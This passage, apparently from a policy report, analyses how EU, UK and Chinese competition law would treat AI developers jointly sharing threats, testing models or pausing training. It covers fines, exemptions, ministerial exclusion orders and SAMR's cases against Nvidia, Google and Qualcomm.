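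The Commission has not settled whether competition makes AI safer, in which case a pause would remove a safeguard, or makes developers cut corners, in which case a pause might be indispensable. Ribera's department would handle a request for guidance. Von der Leyen's speech would help applicants show that their agreement serves a Commission priority, but it is far too general to protect them from a fine. The Commission has meanwhile been using the AI Act to question OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, so its officials may soon know more about the dangers than a competition lawyer could put in an application.

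### The revision of Regulation 1/2003

The procedure may change. The Commission consulted on a revision of Regulation 1/2003 between July and October 2025 (European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003*). According to Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* (2026), 73 companies, law firms, associations and others responded. The Commission planned to publish a proposal in the third quarter of 2026, with agreement among member states from 2027 onwards (MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025)). It appears not to have published one by early December.

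The revision is mainly about investigations and administrative burdens, and there is no sign that the Commission wants to bring back notifications. AI companies could still ask legislators for a smaller change, such as a right to an answer within a fixed time when a public body has identified a serious danger. Such a change would come too late for a pause in 2027.

### If no answer comes

A developer that goes ahead without an answer risks a fine of up to 10% of its group's worldwide turnover in the previous year. Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be around $40 billion.

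Actual fines are usually much lower because the Commission starts from European sales of the products concerned. Suppose a developer sells €1 billion of AI services a year in Europe and joins a five-month pause. Under its fining guidelines, the Commission can take up to 30% of annual sales for each year of the infringement, and it counts anything under six months as half a year. For agreements that limit output, it adds another 15% to 25% of annual sales, however short the agreement was. If the Commission chose 20% for both, the fine would be €300 million before any adjustments (€100 million for the half-year and €200 million for the additional amount).

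The Commission can be lenient when the law is unclear. In 2014 it found that Motorola had abused its patents by seeking an injunction against Apple, but it imposed no fine, partly because the EU courts had not yet ruled on the question. An AI developer could ask for the same treatment.

The agreement would also be void, so if one developer resumed training early, the others could not get a European court to enforce the pause against it. They would need another way to make sure everyone complied, such as inspections or publicity.

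National authorities can also enforce Article 101 and impose fines. They lose that power over a case if the Commission opens its own proceedings, but if the Commission stays silent, authorities in all 27 member states remain free to act.

Customers and competitors can sue in national courts even if no competition authority has acted. They can recover their actual loss, lost profits and interest, but not the triple damages available in the United States. EU rules presume that a cartel caused harm unless the defendants show otherwise. Each participant is generally liable for the whole loss, so a claimant can seek all of it from the richest of the four developers without suing the others.

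Proving the size of the loss would be difficult, because nobody can observe what a model would have been worth if the companies had released it. An individual subscriber might have lost €60, too little to justify a lawsuit, and when the Commission proposed the current damages rules, it acknowledged that consumers rarely succeeded in getting compensation (PYMNTS). But the Netherlands and Portugal allow collective claims for large groups of consumers, and a business that had built its products around an expected model could claim far more. A claimant could also ask for an injunction, which doesn't require calculating past losses and could end the pause while it still mattered.

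### Would the Commission leave safety cooperation alone?

Many AI developers probably assume that the Commission would never punish them for trying to prevent a disaster, and they have some reason to. The Commission chooses its cases, and it adopted only 225 enforcement decisions between May 2004 and August 2024, or about 11 a year, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024). It would be strange for the Commission to target a group that shared reports of attacks and left out prices and release dates, especially after the president's speech.

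That is probably good enough for threat sharing and well-run joint testing. Customers lose little or nothing from either, so private claimants would have little to sue over.

A pause is different because the people it harms can sue without the Commission. In the United States, four subscribers sued six days after Amodei's essay appeared, when no authority had announced a case. Without a Commission decision, European claimants would have to prove the infringement themselves, which would be hard, though less so if the companies had signed an agreement. The Commission could submit views to the court supporting the developers, but the judge could disagree.

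The Commission's restraint might not last, either. It generally has five years after an infringement ends to impose a fine, and longer if it starts investigating in that time. Von der Leyen's term is due to end in 2029, so the Commission under her successor could still fine participants in a pause that ended in 2027. To support pacing in a way that also protects developers from private claims, the Commission would have to adopt its first Article 10 decision.

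## How UK law would treat the agreement

Since the Brexit transition ended in 2020, the Commission has had no power to enforce Article 101 in the United Kingdom. The main British statute is the *Competition Act 1998*. Its "Chapter I prohibition" on anticompetitive agreements closely follows Article 101, including the rule on restrictions by object, so most of the EU analysis also applies in Britain. But the British prohibition can apply to a coordinated pause more easily than Article 101 can, and consumers can bring a class action that the CMA cannot stop. A government minister can also exclude an agreement from the prohibition, a power with no real equivalent in EU law.

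### A pause carried out in London

Parliament widened the territorial reach of the prohibition in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Since 1 January 2025, according to Gowling WLG's *UK competition law investigations*, it has covered an agreement in either of these situations:

- the companies implement it in the UK, or intend to, and it may affect trade there;
- it is likely to have an "immediate, substantial, and foreseeable effect" on trade within the UK, even if they implement it somewhere else.

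Before 2025, UK law covered only agreements in the first situation. The addition is close to the EU's qualified effects test, and a joint delay in releasing models would probably meet it for the same reasons.

The argument that a pause in training has no immediate effect is weaker in Britain because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. If the company halted training runs that its London staff manage, it would arguably be implementing the agreement in the UK. The CMA would then have to show only that the pause may affect British trade, and the effect would not have to be immediate.

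The CMA can also compel overseas companies to produce documents in a Competition Act investigation. Bristows' *DMCC Act* describes a Court of Appeal ruling against Volkswagen and BMW that confirmed this power. Anthropic could not refuse such a demand merely because it keeps its files in San Francisco.

### Where British courts can depart from EU rulings

British courts and the CMA must generally follow EU competition judgments from before 2021, but later ones don't bind them. The 2008 beef processors' case therefore still counts against a pause. The *European Superleague* judgment came in 2023, so developers could argue in a British court that the *Wouters* exception can still excuse a restriction by object if it is necessary for a legitimate aim. That would be a bold argument, because a British judge might well find the European court's later reasoning persuasive.

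British judges have also been sceptical of safety as a defence. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, required its contractors to have their safety credentials checked through one scheme. Achilles, which wanted to offer an alternative, sued. Network Rail argued that a single scheme was necessary for safety. In 2019 the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court, found that the rule broke competition law because other schemes could serve the same purpose if they met suitable requirements. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2020.

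AI developers who agreed on common release tests should therefore avoid naming one laboratory as the only acceptable tester. They could set a standard for laboratories and accept results from any that meets it.

A US order to pause would also be a weaker defence than a British one. The Competition Act excludes agreements made to comply with a legal requirement, but this exclusion is meant for requirements under UK law. Developers obeying a US statute would have to rely on European case law about compulsion, which has never clearly covered an order of that kind.

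### The section 9 exemption

Section 9 of the Competition Act exempts a restrictive agreement that meets the same four conditions as Article 101(3), and the companies again have to prove that theirs does. UK and EU law differ mainly in how the authorities treat agreements that benefit society. The European Commission defines sustainability broadly, which gives AI developers a possible argument for exemption. The CMA's 2023 guidance covers environmental agreements but not those with wider social aims, according to Freshfields' *Antitrust & ESG* (2023). A coordinated pause would save a lot of electricity, but the CMA would be very unlikely to accept it as a climate agreement for that reason.

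The CMA normally counts only the benefits to consumers in the markets that an agreement affects. It makes an exception for agreements that combat climate change, counting their climate benefits to all UK consumers, but the developers have no similar exception for AI safety agreements.

Suppose a pause costs 5 million British subscribers £50 each, or £250 million in total, and the CMA values preventing one death at £2 million. The pause would have to prevent the equivalent of 125 deaths to offset that cost. This means reducing each person's risk of death by one in 40,000 if the CMA counts only benefits to subscribers, or by about one in 550,000 if it counts benefits to the whole population of about 69 million.

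There is a good argument for treating catastrophic AI risk like climate change, since both threaten everyone, whether or not they buy the product. But the CMA has already refused to extend the approach to biodiversity loss, a closer case, although many respondents to its consultation asked it to. Freshfields report that the CMA accepted that biodiversity loss and climate change were similar in many respects, but refused because biodiversity loss has more varied causes. It promised to keep the question under review. AI developers would need the CMA to change its policy, and they could not safely sign on the assumption that it would.

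### Excluding an agreement by ministerial order

Under Schedule 3 to the Competition Act, the Secretary of State can by order exclude an agreement from the Chapter I prohibition for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". The order can cover one agreement or every agreement of a particular description, and can be limited to specified circumstances. It can also treat the prohibition as never having applied, which would protect companies that had to act before the order was made.

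The order would give stronger protection in the UK than an export certificate gives in the US. A certificate leaves private parties a limited right to sue, but neither the CMA nor a customer has a Chapter I claim against an agreement outside the Chapter I prohibition. The order would have no effect in the EU.

Ministers have used the power sparingly. Several early orders were for the defence industry, including *The Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2007*, which covered work on weapons. That order also excluded some conduct from the separate ban on abusing a dominant position. *The Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2012* let oil companies coordinate if fuel supplies were disrupted. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, ministers made orders for supermarkets, health services and the ferries to the Isle of Wight.

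The ferry order is the most useful precedent for a pause. After passenger numbers collapsed, the order let rival operators coordinate timetables and routes, so they could agree to run fewer sailings. Most emergency exclusions help companies maintain supply, but this one shows that a minister can also exempt competitors who jointly reduce it. However, the ferry operators were responding to a fall in demand, while AI developers would be withholding something customers badly want.

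The 2012 fuel order is a better model for timing because the government prepared it for disruptions that had not yet happened. An AI order could work the same way, taking effect only when a minister declared that a specified danger had appeared. Developers might then be able to stop together within days of finding such a danger.

No government has proposed an AI order. To be convincing, it would probably have to:

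- rest on evidence from a public body, such as the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced models;
- name the dangerous capability and cover only models that have it;
- end on a fixed date unless the minister renews it;
- require the developers to send the government a copy of their agreement;
- exclude any discussion of prices, customers or launches after the pause.

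The supermarket order contained versions of the last two conditions. It required companies to notify the government of their agreements and did not allow them to share information about costs or prices.

The minister could make the order without a new Act or a prior vote in Parliament, although either House could annul it. An opponent could also ask the High Court to review it. Judges usually give ministers wide discretion on public safety, but they would expect reasons. An order based on four chief executives' opinion of their own products would be much easier to challenge than one based on AISI's test results.

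### What the CMA has offered so far

For most agreements between competitors, companies have to judge for themselves whether they comply with UK competition law, using the CMA's *Guidance on the application of the Chapter I prohibition* (2023). The UK also has its own block exemption for research and development, dating from 2022, so developers who meet the conditions of the EU version should check the UK conditions separately.

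Companies planning an environmental agreement get more help. Under its "open-door policy", the CMA reviews their plans and gives informal guidance. If it raises no concerns, or the companies address those it raises, it promises not to fine them or try to have their directors disqualified. The CMA's *Submission guide* warns that companies lose the protection from fines if they withhold relevant information, and that the CMA may decline a request.

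The policy works reasonably fast. The CMA published its guidance in October 2023 and gave its first answer, to the Fairtrade Foundation, that December. The European Commission took far longer to issue its first letters.

AI developers can't use the CMA's open-door policy for a safety agreement, but the CMA has offered something similar outside environmental policy. In November 2023, it said it would not prioritise investigations into drug makers that negotiated with each other, within set limits, to make combined treatments available to NHS patients. The CMA could publish a similar statement about AI threat sharing or joint testing without new legislation.

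The CMA has also invited companies to ask for this kind of help. In *Collaborating with other businesses* (2025), it says it "may be able to step in" if legal uncertainty is deterring useful cooperation. It is particularly interested in the eight sectors of the government's industrial strategy, which include digital technology. Emailing the address given in the document would be an easy first step for the Frontier Model Forum. But the CMA promises only to consider what companies send, and it offers no protection from fines.

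By early December 2026, neither the CMA nor the government appeared to have said how competition law applies to safety cooperation between AI developers. The CMA (2026) published a statement on 24 November about consumer protection and Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. On 16 November, the CMA and three other regulators had written to ministers about such agents, according to the DRCF (2026), the forum through which the four coordinate.

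### The Manchester Compact and the Dumfries House Principles

Despite this silence, the British government is worried about AI. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that the world was nearing "a dangerous tipping point" at which AI systems could build themselves without human control. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days before. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact".

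*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims for the proposed compact. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The announcement does not mention competition law or a coordinated pause.

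The compact could still matter to developers if it became a binding treaty, because a separate power in Schedule 3 lets the Secretary of State exclude agreements to avoid a conflict with the UK's international obligations. However, G20 declarations are normally political promises, and a promise to keep humans in control would be too vague to conflict with the Competition Act. The government intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). An exclusion order would fit that policy, since the power already exists.

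Some of the companies have also made joint commitments in the UK. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Negotiations began about two months earlier, after King Charles invited the participants to a meeting in Scotland. General principles are unlikely to restrict competition, but if the signatories later turned them into a shared release timetable, the King's invitation would not protect them from UK competition law.

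### Fines, prosecution and class actions

The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its group's worldwide turnover, the same maximum as in the EU. A British fine would be in addition to any from the Commission, as it was for the carmakers in the recycling case.

Unlike EU law, UK law makes some cartels a crime for the individuals involved. The offence covers competitors who agree to limit supply or production in the UK, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison. Prosecutions are rare, and Parliament exempted arrangements that the companies disclose properly. One way to do this is to publish the details in the London Gazette, an official newspaper, before carrying out the agreement. Developers planning a pause should publish such a notice, although it would not protect the companies from fines or damages.

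Lawsuits by customers may be the greater financial risk. Since 2015 the Competition Appeal Tribunal has been able to hear "opt-out" collective actions, in which one representative sues for everyone in a defined group. Group members living in the UK are included automatically unless they opt out. The representative doesn't have to wait for the CMA to find an infringement, and the tribunal can award damages to the group as a whole without working out each person's loss.

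The 5 million subscribers in the earlier example would together have a £250 million claim. Specialist funders pay for such cases in return for a share of the proceeds. The tribunal must first approve the representative and decide that the claims are suitable to be heard together. In 2020 the Supreme Court made this stage easier to pass in *Merricks v Mastercard*, a claim about card fees on behalf of about 46 million people.

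The outcome of that case should reassure the developers a little, because the parties settled a claim once worth about £14 billion for £200 million. But in October 2025 the tribunal ruled against Apple over its App Store charges, in a case worth up to £1.5 billion. The government began a review of opt-out claims in 2025, so the rules may change before any such case reaches trial.

Even if the CMA promised not to act against the agreement, claimants could still bring a collective action. HSF Kramer's *CMA issues first informal guidance to assist businesses in implementing sustainability agreements* (2023) points out that, even under the open-door policy, protection from CMA fines does not necessarily prevent private claims or action by foreign authorities. The CMA may intervene in a case about an environmental agreement on which it gave guidance, but the tribunal would reach its own decision.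 Claimants could also ask for an injunction to end the pause.

### The likely result for joint testing and for a pause

Joint testing would probably be lawful if the developers did not share test results or launch dates for unreleased models with each other. Britain already has a public body that could run the tests, since the government has offered AISI's help with independent evaluations. If each developer submitted its models to AISI separately, the companies might not need an agreement with each other.

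A general six-month pause on new models would probably break the Chapter I prohibition. It would probably not qualify for exemption under section 9, for the same reasons as under Article 101(3). The CMA might still choose not to investigate, given the prime minister's warnings, but a funded claimant would have no reason to hold back from suing.

A narrow pause has much better prospects in Britain than in the EU, if the government wants it. If AISI found that a particular group of models could, for example, help an amateur build a biological weapon, the Secretary of State could make an order excluding an agreement to withhold those models until the developers had fixed the problem. One minister could do this within days, and the order would prevent Chapter I fines and damages claims for the conduct it covered. Without an order, the developers would have to defend even a narrow pause under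 section 9, possibly years later and before a tribunal that knew the catastrophe had not happened.

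## How Chinese law would treat the agreement

If American developers paused together, customers in the EU and the UK would wait longer for new models, but few people in mainland China would notice, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their chatbots there. Chinese competition law may therefore not apply to a general pause. It is more likely to apply to an agreement that keeps models or computing power away from Chinese companies. That could include some threat sharing, although this is the easiest kind of agreement to defend in Europe.

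### What the Anti-Monopoly Law prohibits

China's main competition statute is the Anti-Monopoly Law of 2007. Amendments passed in June 2022 took effect that August, according to NPC Observer's *Anti-Monopoly Law of the People's Republic of China*. The amended text, in China Daily's *Anti-Monopoly Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022), prohibits "monopoly agreements", which include concerted practices as well as contracts. Article 17 bars competitors from agreeing to fix prices, limit output or sales, divide markets, jointly boycott anyone, or restrict "the development of new technologies or products". An agreement to stop training new models fits the last of these prohibitions almost exactly, and an agreement to delay releasing finished models also looks like a limit on sales.

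A manufacturer that sets its retailers' prices can avoid the prohibition by proving that the agreement does not restrict competition. Article 17 gives competitors no such defence, although an agreement must still restrict competition in some way to meet the definition of a monopoly agreement. The developers would have to qualify for an exemption or show that the law did not apply to their agreement.

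Anyone who organises a monopoly agreement, or gives companies substantive help in concluding one, faces the same fines as the participants. A laboratory that helped design a pause and then inspected training runs would be at risk, as the Swiss consultancy was in *AC-Treuhand*.

### Models that are not on sale in China

Article 2 of China's Anti-Monopoly Law extends the law to conduct outside China that eliminates or restricts competition in the Chinese domestic market. This test is looser than the European and British effects tests because the effect in China need not be immediate, substantial or foreseeable.

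China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) would struggle to find an effect on competition in China if the companies were delaying models that Chinese customers can't buy. Some people in China do reach American chatbots through virtual private networks and resellers, but the companies forbid this. Chinese regulators can also block foreign AI services that don't comply with the country's 2023 rules on generative AI, and it would be odd for one Chinese authority to defend access to a product that another was blocking.

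SAMR could instead argue, as in *Intel*, that the agreement would affect China through another company's products. If a foreign software company sold a product in China that ran on an American model, a pause might make that product worse. A developer should find out what its business customers sell in China before assuming that its agreement has no effect there.

Chinese developers would probably gain from a six-month pause by their American rivals, so an official who wanted them to catch up would have little reason to object.

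SAMR could, however, call the agreement a boycott if it required the developers to keep their models out of China. A developer that decides alone not to serve Chinese customers has made no agreement, so the companies should set their China policies separately and record when and why each did so.

### The grounds for exemption

Article 20 exempts an agreement if a company can prove that it falls under one of seven grounds. Two of them, which cover small businesses and recessions, have little to do with AI safety, but the other five might apply.

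| Ground | Agreement it might fit | Further proof about competition and consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing technology, or researching and developing new products | Joint research into safety tests | Required |
| Improving quality, cost or efficiency through common specifications and standards | Common release tests | Required |
| Serving public interests such as energy conservation, environmental protection or disaster relief | A pause to prevent a catastrophe | Required |
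| Safeguarding legitimate interests in foreign trade or economic cooperation | Possibly an agreement against foreign theft of models | Not required |
| Any other circumstance set out in a law or State Council regulation | An agreement that the Chinese government has decided to allow | Not required |

The public-interest ground lists disaster relief only as an example, so it could also cover preventing an AI catastrophe, which is somewhat similar. But the companies would also have to prove that the agreement would not substantially restrict competition in the relevant market and that it could benefit consumers.

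Much would depend on how SAMR defined the market, which the law bases partly on the region in which companies compete. If SAMR looked only at China, where the American models are not on sale, the developers could probably meet the competition condition. If it looked at a worldwide market for advanced models, a pause by most of the leading companies would almost certainly fail that condition.

The consumer condition seems easier to meet than its EU equivalent, because the Chinese text does not require the benefits to make up fully for the harm. However, under SAMR's 2023 rules on monopoly agreements, the agreement's necessity for achieving the benefit is a relevant factor. The developers would therefore have to justify the scope of a pause, as they would in the EU.

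The foreign-trade ground is attractive because it requires no proof about competition or consumers. It seems to be China's counterpart to the Webb-Pomerene Act, meant to let Chinese exporters act together, though the text does not specify whose interests count. American developers who relied on it to withhold models from Chinese companies would be asking SAMR to put foreign interests ahead of Chinese ones.

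The last ground is the closest Chinese equivalent to the British minister's exclusion order. The State Council, China's cabinet, could issue a regulation exempting a particular kind of AI safety agreement. It would presumably do so only if the Chinese government already wanted the agreement.

### Fines and the turnover problem

If companies carry out a monopoly agreement, SAMR must order them to stop, confiscate their unlawful gains and fine them between 1% and 10% of the previous year's turnover. EU law has the same maximum but no minimum. If they sign the agreement but never carry it out, the maximum fine in China is 3 million yuan, or about $400,000. Companies that agreed to a conditional pause whose conditions never arose would therefore risk a much smaller fine in China than in the EU.

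Executives who are personally responsible can be fined up to 1 million yuan. China introduced these personal fines in 2022 and raised the maximum fine for agreements that companies do not carry out, which had been 500,000 yuan, according to a comparison in Hunan Today (2022).

The 2022 amendment also lets SAMR set the fine at two to five times the normal amount if a violation is "extremely serious" and has an extremely bad impact and extremely serious consequences. The increased fine can be at most half of a company's annual turnover. The law does not give examples of violations that meet this standard.

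It is also unclear whether "turnover" means sales in China or sales worldwide. The Chinese wording reproduced by Hunan Today refers to the previous year's sales without naming a territory. The authorities have used sales in China in their best-known cases. China's fine against the chip company Qualcomm in 2015 was 8% of its sales in China, and SAMR's fine against Alibaba in 2021 was 4% of its domestic sales. Both fines were for abuse of dominance, but the law uses the same measure for agreements. A timeline in Caixin's *China Opens Antitrust Probe Into Qualcomm Over Israeli Chip Deal* (2025) also describes the 10% maximum as a share of sales in China, but neither that description nor the past cases oblige SAMR to use sales in China in future.

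The fine could be large for a company like Qualcomm, which earned $17.8 billion in China in its 2024 financial year, or 46% of its revenue according to Caixin. A 10% fine would be about $1.8 billion if based on Chinese sales alone and about $3.9 billion if based on worldwide sales. The highest multiplier would raise the worldwide figure to more than $19 billion.

When setting a penalty, SAMR must consider the nature, seriousness and duration of the violation and how far the company has eliminated the consequences, so a short pause should draw less than the maximum penalty. SAMR can also reduce or waive the penalty for a company that voluntarily reports an agreement and supplies important evidence, so any of the four developers could try to protect itself by reporting the others.

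A company under investigation can offer to change its conduct, and SAMR can suspend the case if it accepts the offer. But the 2023 rules don't allow suspension for agreements between competitors on price, output or market division. The developers could get a suspension only if SAMR classified their pause as a restriction on new technology rather than a limit on output.

Anyone who suffers a loss because of the agreement can sue in a Chinese court, and public prosecutors can bring a case if the agreement harms the public interest.

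### Companies with other business in China

Google closed its search engine in mainland China in 2010, but it still sells advertising to Chinese exporters, and Chinese phone makers use its Android software. Microsoft, which belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, sells software and cloud services in China. SAMR can inspect a company's premises there, copy its files and look into its bank accounts. It can also fine a company up to 1% of turnover for obstructing an investigation.

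These companies have assets and sales that SAMR could reach even if their AI models had never been sold in China. SAMR would still need to show that the agreement restricted competition there, and a company's Shanghai office would not prove that a pause in California did so. But having that office would give the company a strong reason to settle.

It is harder to say how the law would apply to SpaceXAI, because Elon Musk also runs Tesla, which builds cars in Shanghai. The Anti-Monopoly Law's definition of a business does not mention corporate groups, so it is unclear when SAMR could count one company's sales against another company with the same leader. Musk would presumably consider the effect on Tesla before signing anything that would displease the Chinese government.

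### Companies with none

Anthropic does not sell its models in China and appears to have no other significant business there. If "turnover" means sales in China, its fine for carrying out a pause would fall under a rule for companies with no turnover in the previous year. That rule caps the fine at 5 million yuan (about $700,000), or five times that in an extremely serious case, both trivial sums for a leading AI developer.

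If "turnover" means worldwide sales, the fine could run into billions of dollars, but SAMR would have difficulty collecting it because an American court would be unlikely to enforce it. The developer would mainly lose the chance to enter the Chinese market later, and its executives might have to avoid travelling to China.

A company that stays out of China therefore has two defences: its conduct has little effect on Chinese customers, and SAMR has few ways to punish it. A company that plans to enter China in a few years has only the first, because SAMR could collect any unpaid fine once the company entered the market.

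### Agreements that involve Chinese developers

A pause that included Chinese developers such as Alibaba or DeepSeek would be safer for the world, because fewer companies would continue development. It would also remove the territorial argument against applying Chinese law, because Chinese companies would be restricting their own research in China and Chinese customers would wait longer for the models they use. The agreement would probably break Article 17 unless the companies proved a ground for exemption.

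Companies would be unwise to seek an agreement with Chinese developers without the Chinese government's support. The third step of Amodei's plan, in which governments seek terms with authoritarian states, would therefore have to come before any private agreement with Chinese companies. If the Chinese government agreed to limits, a State Council regulation could exempt the companies that carried them out. Informal instructions from a ministry would give much weaker protection. Article 44 forbids government bodies from abusing their powers to force companies into monopolistic conduct, so a Chinese developer might doubt whether the instructions were lawful.

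An agreement to limit supply to Chinese developers would carry the most legal risk. Suppose Google, Microsoft and other cloud companies agreed not to rent computing power to any Chinese AI lab. The labs' costs would rise, and their customers in China would get worse models. The agreement would thus have an effect in China, it would look like a boycott, and its victims would be eager to complain. The law requires SAMR, China's antitrust regulator, to investigate a victim's written complaint if it includes facts and evidence.

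The US government already restricts this kind of supply. A rule announced on 16 November 2026 requires data centres anywhere in the world to have an American licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). A cloud company that obeys this rule by itself has not made an agreement with its competitors. If the companies decided together to refuse smaller orders too, those extra refusals would result from their own agreement.

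When American developers share information about distillation, the lab accused of copying their models could be both a Chinese national champion and the complainant in an antitrust case. The developers' best protection would be to share evidence about particular accounts and let each company decide what to block. A joint blacklist of Chinese companies, or an agreement to refuse them all service, would look much more like a boycott.

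### Nvidia, Google and Qualcomm

SAMR has opened cases against three large American technology companies since late 2024. None of the cases concerned an agreement between competitors, but they are the best available evidence of how SAMR treats companies like the AI developers.

The case against Nvidia stems from its $7 billion purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli networking company. China approved the deal in April 2020 on seven conditions, two of which it kept secret. The public ones required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on non-discriminatory terms and to keep its products compatible with competitors'. SAMR opened an investigation in December 2024 and nine months later made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken both the Anti-Monopoly Law and the conditions. *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026) reports that SAMR had not announced final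 findings by early December 2026.

Nvidia has told investors that the findings relate to its compliance with US export controls, which required it to sell less powerful products to China. If so, SAMR was prepared to treat complying with US law as a violation of Chinese law, which is a bad sign for developers who hope to use a US order as a defence. American companies apparently can't count on China for the leniency that its government sought for Chinese vitamin C exporters in US courts. However, Nvidia had also accepted specific supply conditions, which the AI developers have not.

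The Google investigation, which began in February 2025, dealt with Android's dominance and its effect on Chinese phone makers such as Oppo and Xiaomi, according to OODA Loop's *China drops Google antitrust probe during US trade talks*. In September the Financial Times reported, citing people briefed on the decision, that SAMR was dropping the case. The US and China were negotiating over trade at the time, and Bloomberg's *China Drops Google Probe During US Trade Talks, FT Says* (2025) suggested that the decision could be viewed as a peace offering before a call between the two presidents.

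On 10 October 2025 SAMR announced an investigation into Qualcomm's purchase of Autotalks, an Israeli maker of chips for cars. The deal was too small to require a filing, but Chinese law lets SAMR demand one if it has evidence that a merger may restrict competition. In March 2024 SAMR told Qualcomm in writing to file and to wait for approval. Two days later Qualcomm replied that it would abandon the deal, but it completed the purchase in June 2025 without telling SAMR, according to an official quoted by China Daily (2025).

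No outcome has been reported. Qualcomm (2026) did not mention the investigation among the legal proceedings in its accounts for the quarter ending in June 2026, perhaps because the case had ended or because the company did not consider it important enough to include.

### Enforcement or leverage

SAMR described the Qualcomm case as routine law enforcement, and its account of the facts is fairly persuasive. Any competition authority would object if a company promised to abandon a merger and then completed it. Nvidia had accepted conditions about supply, and SAMR was entitled to check whether the company had complied. The complaint against Google also had a precedent, since the European Commission had fined the company €4.34 billion over Android in 2018.

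The timing is harder to explain as routine. SAMR announced the Nvidia investigation a week after the United States tightened chip export controls, and the Google case on the day new US tariffs took effect. The Qualcomm case came shortly before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, as Bloomberg's *China Opens Antitrust Probe of Qualcomm's Autotalks Deal* (2025) noted.

The two governments then seem to have bargained over the cases. The White House's account of the November 2025 trade deal, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), lists a Chinese commitment to end investigations of American companies in the semiconductor supply chain, including antitrust investigations. An unnamed US official quoted by SupplyChainBrain said that this covered Nvidia and Qualcomm. Yet the Nvidia case was still open more than a year later. The Chinese government may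 have promised less than the White House thought, or it may have found the open case useful.

SAMR probably chooses cases that have some legal basis, while politics influences when it opens and closes them. The Anti-Monopoly Law places competition enforcement under the leadership of the Communist Party, so SAMR lacks the independence that the European Commission and the CMA claim. A published pause agreement between American developers would give SAMR grounds for a case that it could open whenever the Chinese government wanted something from Washington.

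For now, the Chinese government seems to want calm. In late November 2026 it extended a suspension of its export curbs on several critical minerals while it waited to see how the United States would enforce the new chip rules. According to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), the government kept its options for retaliation open, and Xi wants stable relations with the United States before a leadership congress in 2027. A developer that relied on this calm would depend on a trade truce that could end long before SAMR lost interest in the agreement.

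### Complying with American law in China

China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 might also apply. It prohibits organisations from carrying out discriminatory foreign restrictions against Chinese citizens and companies, and lets the victims sue. A US order to withhold dangerous models only from Chinese companies might count as discriminatory, and an American company that obeyed it could then face claims in China. An order that stopped developers from releasing such models anywhere in the world would not single out China.

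This risk seems to be growing. PBS News' *Trump administration issues new warning to U.S. companies about risks in China* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the US government warned that recent moves by Beijing had made it increasingly risky for companies to comply with American laws. Companies with staff or assets in China would need up-to-date advice on Chinese law, including any rules adopted in 2026, before signing an agreement that treats Chinese customers differently.

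### Asking SAMR in advance

The Anti-Monopoly Law has a procedure for clearing mergers in advance but none for clearing agreements between competitors. Article 20 requires the companies to prove that they qualify for an exemption, and they would normally have to do so after SAMR had started investigating. They could approach SAMR informally, but the law gives them no right to an answer and no protection if the answer is favorable. A 2011 memorandum between the US and Chinese antitrust agencies doesn't create such a right either.

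The State Council's anti-monopoly commission can issue guidelines, so the Chinese authorities could explain how Article 20 applies to AI safety without amending the law. The law's provisions on technology cover companies that use data or algorithms to restrict competition, not competitors that agree to make their models safer. Developers should have Chinese lawyers check SAMR's latest guidance on AI before they approach the agency.

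Developers might be able to use the merger procedure if they set up a jointly controlled company to test their models. If the deal was large enough, they would have to notify SAMR and wait for its review, which can take up to 180 days from a complete filing. SAMR can pause the review if it needs more information. In 2014, China used its merger powers to block a shipping alliance that American regulators had allowed.

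SAMR can also attach conditions to its approval. It might require the testing company to serve Chinese developers on the same terms as American ones, which could conflict with US export controls. Such conditions can last for years. Nvidia has been able to ask for the removal of the conditions on its purchase of Mellanox since April 2026, six years after it accepted them, but they remain binding until SAMR agrees.

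## How earlier US-approved agreements fared abroad

In four well-documented cases, companies with US antitrust protection then had to deal with foreign authorities. The cases involve soda ash exporters, transatlantic airlines, oil companies with a plan for sharing supplies in an emergency, and the shipping alliance that China blocked in 2014. The US protection took a different form each time. The soda ash exporters only had to register with the FTC, the shipping lines needed a regulator not to object, the airlines obtained a formal grant of immunity, and the oil companies had a defence that Congress wrote into law.

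### Soda ash in Europe

Soda ash is a white powder used mainly to make glass. American producers refine it from ore mined mostly in Wyoming, which costs much less than making it synthetically, as European producers do. In December 1983 six American producers agreed to export only through a jointly owned company, the American Natural Soda Ash Corporation (ANSAC), except to Canada and in a few other cases. ANSAC decided what to ship, to whom and at what price.

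ANSAC had registered with the FTC under the Webb-Pomerene Act, as the federal district court for eastern Pennsylvania noted in an antitrust case against its members. The members won that case on appeal in 1992 because the Act's exemption covered them.

The US exemption did not help ANSAC in Europe. ANSAC stayed out of the European Community at first, then notified its agreement to the European Commission in December 1988 and asked for clearance or an exemption. The Commission refused two years later, for the reasons set out in its *Commission Decision of 19 December 1990* (1991).

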